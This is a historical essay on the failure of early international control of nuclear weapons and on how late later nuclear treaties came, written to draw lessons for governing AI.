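On 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short secret agreement, now published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the weapon in order to bring it under international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

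Three days later Roosevelt discussed the subject with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Roosevelt mentioned that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who shared Bohr's concerns, had come to see him about what would happen after the war. Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

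Bohr's proposal was also vague. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), their study of the years 1944 to 1951, that he did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Nobody knows whether an early approach to Stalin would have helped. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the Allies would have given away little by telling him and might have earned some trust. But he might have taken the news as confirmation that he needed a bomb of his own.

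That September Bush and the chemist James Conant gave similar advice from inside the government, telling Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. For a while Stimson hoped the Soviet Union would liberalise in exchange for atomic information, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider a complete misreading of what Soviet leaders wanted. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and was urging a direct agreement with Moscow. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials who are about to leave office may be unusually willing to back idealistic policies.

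The scientists who wrote to Washington in 1945 had less success than Bohr. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its secret for long, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land in front of international observers. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so he left it with an aide. Within days Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. There is no evidence that Truman saw the Franck Report.

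Szilard tried again the day after the first atomic test with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by 68 members of the Chicago laboratory. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack until recently, but no longer did. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, but Groves held it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and did not see it before the bombing.

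The people with the power to decide heard the case for international control in 1944 and rejected it, and most of those who might have argued for it in public did not know that the bomb existed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, officials began to think hard about control only after Hiroshima, largely because of this secrecy. This supports a modest version of the late-regulation claim, in which governments are late to act on risks that some people foresaw early.

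### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada committed to seeking international control. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study it. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

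*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, contained the most detailed American plan of the period. The consultants worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. They initially expected only to list some options and their weaknesses, but they unanimously agreed on a single plan.

The early plans had to address the fact that the same uranium, and many of the same plants, can serve both power stations and bombs. If countries only promised not to make bombs, and inspectors checked that they kept the promise, each country could still lawfully build up the means to make one. Inspectors would then have to work out what each country intended to do with those means. Its rivals would worry about the same question and build plants of their own. Acheson's committee agreed with its consultants that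 an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security. The consultants also thought that an agency that did no research would fall behind the people it was supposed to inspect and might not recognise new dangers.

Their solution, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made its first principle, was to take the dangerous work out of national hands. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would own the plants that made fissile material and carry out any research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as using radioactive materials in medicine or running certain power stations.

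This would make cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who found a uranium refinery that did not belong to the Authority would not need to ask what it was for, because any such refinery would be illegal. The Authority would also know more about the world's ore than any single government did. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants argued that this knowledge would make it better at finding secret operations than any force of inspectors. They accepted that some risk would remain, but thought it should be weighed against the risk of leaving every nation free to arm.

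A government could also break the rules openly, by seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing its own. A seizure would be a clear sign that the country was preparing for war, and others could respond by taking over the plants on their own soil. The plan was meant to give them warning and a roughly equal start, although it could not stop a determined state from making bombs.

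The plan relied partly on two doubtful technical assumptions. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel, making it unsuitable for bombs by mixing in another form of the same element that could not be separated out chemically. They admitted that a country with enough skill and effort could undo this. Other scientists objected as soon as the plan became public. In a press notice on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Department of State (1946) announced that Groves had convened leading Manhattan Project scientists to assess denaturing. They concluded that it would not provide enough safety by itself. The plan also relied on high-grade uranium ore being scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it than anyone expected.

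### What Baruch changed, and how the Soviet Union replied

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and rewrote it. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a very different plan.

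| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The Authority runs them | Private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | Countries keep them |
| Punishment for violations | No fixed penalties; other countries respond | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
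| Security Council veto | Not settled | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Date left to negotiation | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Most of the public argument was about the veto. The five permanent members of the Security Council could each block its decisions, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment. The veto also protected it in a council where the United States had far more friends. Several prominent Americans, including Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought Baruch was fighting over something of little practical value, because if a major power broke the treaty in earnest, the real sanction would be war, which no veto could prevent. But Baruch had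 told the public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

Both governments continued their weapons programmes during the negotiations. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, and the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December. A few days later the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since no plan could work without the Soviet Union, its abstention effectively blocked the proposal.

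The talks continued without result. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, dates the end of the commission to 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The commission stopped useful work around then, but the UN did not formally dissolve it until 1952, which is the date in *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

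### Who should go first?

Even governments that wanted international control would have had to agree on which of them took the first risk. American officials were arguing about this in 1945. Bush had proposed moving in stages, first sharing basic science, then allowing inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. When Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow that December, he left out key passages about the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

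The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first. They left the order of most other steps to negotiation, reasoning that it might affect whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. This was probably their biggest misjudgement, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on an order.

Under the order of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would begin by letting outsiders survey its uranium. Inspections would in time reveal its laboratories and plants, and it could not make them secret again if the agreement collapsed. The United States would keep its bombs until the end and could go on making more for much of the transition. If it then pulled out, it would have lost little. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States had to disclose at the start might save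 a well-equipped rival a year at most.

Secrecy helped protect the Soviet Union from attack. American planners were struggling to find targets there because they knew so little about the country. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured striking before it could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving it an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed. Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war, but Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the United States could use a list of their facilities to choose targets.

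Wallace made much the same criticism at the time. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. He objected that Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

The Soviet order would have left the United States exposed instead. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before inspectors could be sure that nobody was secretly making more. American officials saw those bombs as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. If the Soviet Union then obstructed inspection, the United States could rebuild its arsenal, but it would have lost time and might not discover the danger in time. The fear was reasonable, since the Soviet Union did have a secret bomb programme. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counted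 it as an advantage of the American order that the United States would still be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed partway through, but that same prospect worried the Soviet Union.

In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and a system of inspection take effect at the same time. The United States and its allies refused, partly because countries would still own their plants and inspectors would visit only periodically. Disarmament and inspection are also difficult to carry out in step, because a government can scrap bombs a few at a time and build new ones if the deal fails, but a single visit can permanently reveal the location of a secret plant.

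Zaidi and Dafoe draw on arms control research to describe a more general difficulty. Inspections thorough enough to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no hidden programme would have revealed so much that Soviet leaders would have felt threatened, while less intrusive inspections would not have convinced the United States. In 1946 there may have been no level of inspection that both could accept.

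Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew what the other would be giving up, and most American officials did not know how many bombs their own country had. In January 1946 American military planners drew up an attack on Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. A fair exchange would have been easier to design if both countries had held similar arsenals that they could reduce in equal steps.

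### Why the talks failed

Baruch's changes made the plan easier for the Soviet Union to reject. Summerscales reports that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and criticised American leaders for relying on the UN when they could have approached the Soviet leadership directly. But better drafting would not have solved the problem of the order of steps, because the original report also allowed the United States to keep making bombs during the transition and required the Soviet Union to open itself to foreigners.

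Secrecy also made it harder to correct a mistaken estimate of Soviet progress. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took less than four. Bush, Conant and Szilard had made much more accurate estimates, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging him effectively. Part of Groves's confidence came from a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Officials who believed him had little reason to hurry towards an agreement or make difficult concessions. In February 1946, news of Soviet spying turned many Americans against cooperation.

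More accurate forecasts might have made American leaders keener to negotiate. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that greater alarm, combined with better intelligence about Soviet plants, would also have made a preventive strike on the Soviet programme more realistic. Ending the secrecy would therefore not necessarily have made the world safer.

American domestic politics also limited what the negotiators could offer. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans surveyed did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Byrnes angered powerful senators by leaving them out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined it. The atomic scientists, the strongest lobby for international control, spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home. These quarrels help to explain why Truman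 chose Baruch, but they explain less about why the plans failed, because even a president with full support at home would have needed Soviet cooperation.

American reluctance to give up the nuclear monopoly was a more fundamental cause. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Others hoped it would give them diplomatic leverage. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons existed, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Baruch's team believed they had offered as much as was safe, and preferred no agreement to further concessions. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

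Stalin seems to have been at least as unwilling. After Hiroshima he committed the country fully to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Historians generally think he offered the Gromyko Plan for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up America's. The Soviet position softened somewhat in 1947, when the government proposed periodic inspections of atomic plants, but it still insisted on national ownership and kept working on the bomb.

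The evidence suggests that the American and Soviet governments each preferred having the bomb to the kind of control the other would accept. Either government's refusal would probably have been enough to make the talks fail. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly call the failure overdetermined and argue that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. Writing in 1948, Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he did not think it excused Americans from asking why they had failed.

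### Learning from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe find it more striking that the idea got so far than that it failed. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, and its government officially proposed handing it to an international body. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb and to the war that had just ended, which made ordinary politics look inadequate. The idea also had support from scientists with great public prestige and from officials who cared mainly about American power, whose seniority made their help valuable. But many of these officials backed control only while it was popular or seemed to require little sacrifice, and abandoned it when relations with Moscow worsened.

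They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to focus more on how people formed beliefs and made decisions along the way than on the plan's failure. The evidence is particularly weak on the Soviet side, because historians have written much less about it than about Washington.

This caution is slightly at odds with their judgement that failure was overdetermined. The two can be reconciled, because the changes they think might have saved international control are very large. Examples are Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, which might have brought more accommodating leaders to power, and roughly equal military strength between the United States and the Soviet Union. They do not list small improvements in diplomacy, but so little is known about what Stalin would have accepted that nobody can rule out that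 these would have been enough.

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Their lesson for AI is that rivals cannot be expected to regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Rivals could raise the same objection to an agreement that lets the country with the best AI systems keep them while everyone else submits to inspection.

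If the Baruch Plan had worked, the United States would have kept its nuclear lead only during the transition and eventually given up its bombs. But the plan gave Soviet leaders no way to force it to disarm, so they had to decide whether they believed it would. A version they considered fair would probably have required the United States to give up something important early on, while it still had reason to suspect a secret Soviet programme. Few people in Washington were prepared to do that, and Stalin might have refused even that version.

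## Did nuclear rules come only after the danger was plain?

After the talks on the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a bilateral nuclear agreement until June 1963. More agreements followed over the next three decades. Most came after an accident, a crisis or the appearance of a new bomb, so people who argue that regulation came late often cite them.

### How late the rules were

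The table measures each lag from the year when the activity covered by the rule first became possible to the year when governments agreed on the rule. Some rules took effect later.

| Rule | Capability | Agreed | Gap | Event usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | 1963 | 6 years | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions, 1945 | 1963 | 18 years | Castle Bravo test, 1954; Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
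| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A second country with the bomb, 1949 | 1968 | 19 years | First French and Chinese tests, 1960 and 1964 |
| First strategic arms limits (SALT I) | Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | 1972 | 15 years | None; Soviet missile numbers caught up |
| Export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | A Canadian-supplied reactor running in India, 1960 | 1978 | 18 years | India's first test, 1974 |
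| Stronger IAEA inspections (the Additional Protocol) | Enriched uranium for a bomb, 1945 | 1997 | 52 years | Exposure of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 |

Some of these starting points are debatable. If we count from the first hydrogen device in 1952, for example, the test ban took 11 years instead of 18. But no reasonable starting point makes any of the six rules early, because governments agreed on all of them after the relevant technology was in use.

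The lags are much shorter if measured from the alarming event. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis. The NPT, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, came less than four years after China's test. India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the exporting countries published common rules less than four years later. After the discovery that Iraq had hidden an enrichment programme from inspectors, who visited only the sites it declared, the IAEA took six years to agree on wider powers, although the Acheson–Lilienthal report had raised concerns about hidden plants in 1946.

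The last column of the table also overstates the effect of the events. In 1958 Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961, before the Cuban crisis and before China had a bomb. A committee of nuclear exporters had been drawing up a list of controlled goods since 1971, three years before India's test. Showing that a shock caused a rule requires knowing what governments were already prepared to accept.

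### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion threw radioactive coral into the air, and the debris fell on inhabited islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but reached those on Rongelap only after two days.

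Officials tried to control what the public knew. They failed because the fallout had also hit the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the area the US Navy had marked as dangerous. Its 23 crew members came home with radiation sickness two weeks later, and one died that September.

Some of the danger was foreseen. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that wind would spread radioactive material from a bomb and kill civilians. But the Bravo test changed what people asked governments to do. Until then, diplomats had discussed an end to testing only as part of much broader disarmament plans. Waldegrave (1988), in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, traces the first calls for a separate test ban to Bravo. On 2 April, a month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became the first statesman to propose one.

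The Joint Chiefs of Staff quickly rejected the idea, arguing on 30 April that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. President Dwight Eisenhower was more sympathetic. He complained in May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but he was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep testing. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

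The danger became plain to the public gradually. The commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive element that was getting into food. In 1959 fallout turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer.

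By 1958 public pressure and the cost of the arms race had persuaded the three nuclear powers to negotiate. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March. That summer, experts from both sides proposed 170 monitoring posts to catch any country that broke a test ban. The posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to 1,000 tons of TNT and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5,000 tons. The three countries stopped testing that autumn and began negotiations.

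The talks then stalled over inspection, an issue that had little to do with fallout. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union regarded inspection as a cover for spying and wanted a veto over the visits. New American data wrongly suggested that explosions were even harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

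The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The treaty seems an obvious response to Bravo, since it stopped the tests that spread most of the fallout. Higuchi, in *Political Fallout*, argues that the test ban, first proposed as arms control, had by then also become a measure against pollution. The banned tests were also the ones a country could detect without sending inspectors. Kennedy and Macmillan (1962), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, gave both reasons for offering such a treaty.

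The terms of the treaty therefore cannot show how much of it was due to fallout, but the timing is better evidence. Bravo led to the demand for a separate test ban within weeks and kept fallout in the news for years, which made it politically damaging to refuse to negotiate. It did not settle the dispute over inspections, and without a way around that dispute, the talks might have continued without producing a treaty.

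### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles being set up in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the two governments were close to war. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

The connection between the crisis and the hotline is strong. Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had sometimes taken many hours to arrive, and the Americans once had to decide how to answer two contradictory letters. But the idea of a direct link had come up without success as early as 1958, as Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines*. Both governments had also included faster communications in their disarmament plans in the spring and summer of 1962, though the Soviet Union offered this only as part of a much larger package, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the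 Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed a hotline with the Soviet Union as a stand-alone measure. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, which surprised officials in Washington, and the two countries signed the agreement on 20 June. The hotline, at first a teletype machine at each end, fixed a problem that the crisis had exposed. It did not require either country to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, which must have made it much easier to accept.

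The test ban is a harder case, because most of the treaty existed before the crisis. The United States proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and again with Britain in September 1961. In August 1962 the two allies offered a complete draft treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the sea. The Soviet Union rejected it because it left out underground tests.

A month later the Soviet position had moved. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev offered on 28 September to sign a treaty banning tests in the three environments if all the nuclear powers also suspended underground tests, perhaps for five years, while they negotiated a ban on them. Kennedy replied on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if those negotiations failed, but he thought they were "within striking distance"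 of an agreement. Eight days later, his advisers showed him photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The crisis at first led both leaders to seek a more ambitious treaty. In December Khrushchev wrote that with the Cuban crisis over, they could settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already come down from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said that two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied this. Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six, but the two governments did not agree on a number.

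By the following summer Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer and refused all inspections. On 2 July 1963 he announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the three environments, without the suspension of underground tests he had demanded in September. The Western negotiators brought the August 1962 draft to Moscow unchanged. They dropped a clause that would have allowed some peaceful explosions, the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw from the treaty, and the two sides agreed on a text in ten days.

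Khrushchev's concession was to let underground testing continue. The crisis probably contributed by making both leaders keener to reach an agreement, and Waldegrave says it sharpened the sense that relations had to improve. But Khrushchev had other reasons. His quarrel with China was getting worse, and Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, believed he wanted a treaty to isolate the Chinese, who were determined to test a bomb. The Soviet Union also worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. And the two superpowers had just finished a burst of testing. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, which may have made a halt above ground easier for their armed forces to accept.

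The Cuban missile crisis seems to have brought the limited test ban forward, but a ban would probably have come within a few years anyway, because the two leaders were already close to agreement by early October. Both agreements of 1963 could follow the crisis so quickly because diplomats had been working on them in some form for about five years.

Some writers credit the crisis with much more. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) counts the NPT of 1968 among its results, and Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* adds the talks that led to SALT I. These links are weaker, because the idea of a non-proliferation treaty predated the crisis and SALT I came nearly ten years later. The humiliation in Cuba also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles. Soon afterwards, Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, told an American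 official that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and SALT I froze the numbers at roughly that level.

### Rules that came early

Congress passed the first major nuclear law less than a year after Hiroshima. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan and years before anyone built a nuclear power station. The act put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government ownership of all fissile material in the country, and imposed secrecy on information about making it or using it in weapons.

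The act came late for the bomb but very early for the nuclear industry, which developed under it. It failed in its main purpose abroad. Rosenthal and Stern, in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, point out that secrecy could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, since it had already obtained many of the secrets and had capable scientists of its own. The act also ended wartime cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb. At home, it made one agency responsible both for producing weapons and for much of the safety of testing them, and that agency played down fallout after Bravo.

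Several international bans came before anybody had used the weapon in the way they prohibit:

- **Antarctica:** twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty in 1959 that bars military bases and nuclear explosions there.
- **Orbit:** the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to station nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon.
- **Latin America:** the Treaty of Tlatelolco, also signed in 1967, keeps the region free of nuclear weapons.
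- **The seabed:** a treaty of 1971 forbids governments to fix nuclear weapons to the ocean floor outside a coastal zone.
- **Blinding lasers:** a protocol of 1995 bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

These treaties contradict the late-regulation claim if it allows no exceptions. The Latin American one was partly a response to the Cuban missile crisis, since five of the region's presidents announced in April 1963, six months after the crisis, that they would seek a nuclear-free zone. But no country in the region had a bomb of its own, and none has built one since.

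A sceptic can reply that governments gave up only what they did not want. Nuclear weapons had little military use in Antarctica, and Miller notes that the Antarctic Treaty's main purpose was to make room for science. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, whereas a missile on the ground is easier to control and can be fired at any moment. The seabed treaty did not restrict submarines, which could already hide missiles at sea. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) writes that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and gives a similar explanation for the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which some powerful countries considered less effective than other weapons they had.

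Events after the bans took effect support the sceptic. The Soviet Union did find a use for space. From 1969 it deployed a missile that would enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full circle, to approach the United States from an unexpected direction. American officials accepted that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty. In Latin America, Argentina and Brazil had the most advanced nuclear programmes and the strongest interest in keeping their options open, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco did not fully bind either of them until 1994.

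The ban on blinding lasers fits this pattern less well, because there was evidently some demand for the weapons. The US Army was developing a laser weapon that could damage eyes, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising one in 1995. But armies had many other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol still let them use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, which mattered far more to them.

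A rival explanation is that these bans were simple. Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* (2018) is also excerpted in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, argues that complete bans work better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon. In the Second World War, European armies kept to the ban on using gas against each other but not to limits on bombing cities, partly because nobody could say exactly where the limit was. "No bombs in orbit" is also a clear, complete ban.

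The hydrogen bomb helps separate the two explanations. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949 would have been as simple as a ban on weapons in orbit, but the American government, whose armed forces wanted the bomb, never proposed it. This is only one case, but it suggests that simplicity is not enough to secure an early ban when a major power badly wants the weapon.

It is harder to be sure that governments did not want the weapons they gave up. A successful ban stops the research and testing that might have shown a weapon to be useful, so the weapon later looks unattractive partly because of the ban. Scharre argues that doubt about a new weapon's value can help an early ban, since governments may not think the weapon is worth the risk of an arms race. If so, the best time to ban a weapon is before its military value is known, and some early treaties may have prevented more than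 they appear to.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that rules come either too early to be well informed or too late to be easy to impose. It is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he explained that late change is slow and expensive because industries, habits and other technologies have grown up around the original one. Lead in petrol was one of his examples. By the time people worried seriously about its effect on health, engine makers and refineries had come to depend on it.

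If the dilemma applied fully to nuclear weapons, early rules would miss the important dangers, and late ones would leave most of the existing technology in place. The Atomic Energy Act fits the first prediction quite well, because Congress concentrated on secrecy and ownership and did little about fallout. The later treaties fit the second. The NPT let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons for the time being. The test ban moved testing underground, and Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. This also shows that a late rule can overcome opposition from strong interests by leaving them an acceptable substitute.

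But ignorance does not explain why governments failed to control the bomb itself. Bohr and Bush foresaw an arms race before Hiroshima, and the Franck Report predicted one too. By 1946 nobody in Washington or Moscow doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city. The weapon had not yet had time to become entrenched in Collingridge's sense, since the United States owned fewer than ten bombs at the end of that year. Early control was difficult anyway because the bomb's value was obvious from the start.

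The same thing happened with a smaller decision in 1970. The United States had developed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Critics warned that these would make a first strike more tempting, since one missile could destroy several on the other side. In April the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. The Soviet Union had not yet tested such a missile, so there was still time for a ban.

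Each government then proposed a ban that suited itself. The Americans asked for inspections on Soviet soil, which they had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union wanted to forbid production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. The first American missiles with multiple warheads entered service that June. SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles a few years later. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for President Richard Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

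## How much did nuclear arms control achieve?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. As of 2026, nine countries have them. The number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, and no country has used one in war since August 1945. People who want a treaty or an inspection body for AI often use nuclear arms control as a model, largely because of this record.

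The record does not show what limited the spread and use of nuclear weapons. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, argues that people who compare AI with the bomb give the nuclear treaties too much credit. It puts more weight on superpower pressure, the cost of a weapons programme, political change inside particular countries, and narrow escapes.

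### The fall in warheads

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and estimates that 12,187 remained at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent.

| Country | Warheads, start of 2026 | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | Recognised nuclear state |
| United States | 5,042 | Recognised nuclear state |
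| China | 620 | Recognised nuclear state; joined in 1992 |
| France | 370 | Recognised nuclear state; joined in 1992 |
| Britain | 225 | Recognised nuclear state |
| India | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | 90 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 60 | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Officials often credit arms control agreements for the fall in warhead numbers, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of it happened in the 1990s. The world total did not peak until fourteen years after SALT I. As the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in July 1991 cutting their long-range forces. That autumn, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Better relations made both the treaty and the voluntary cuts possible,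 so it is hard to say how many warheads the two countries would have cut without the treaty. Its inspections did at least let each country confirm that the other was cutting too.

More recently, the total number of warheads has become misleading. It fell by 144 during 2025, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, while the number available to armed forces rose by 141, to 9,745. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber those being scrapped.

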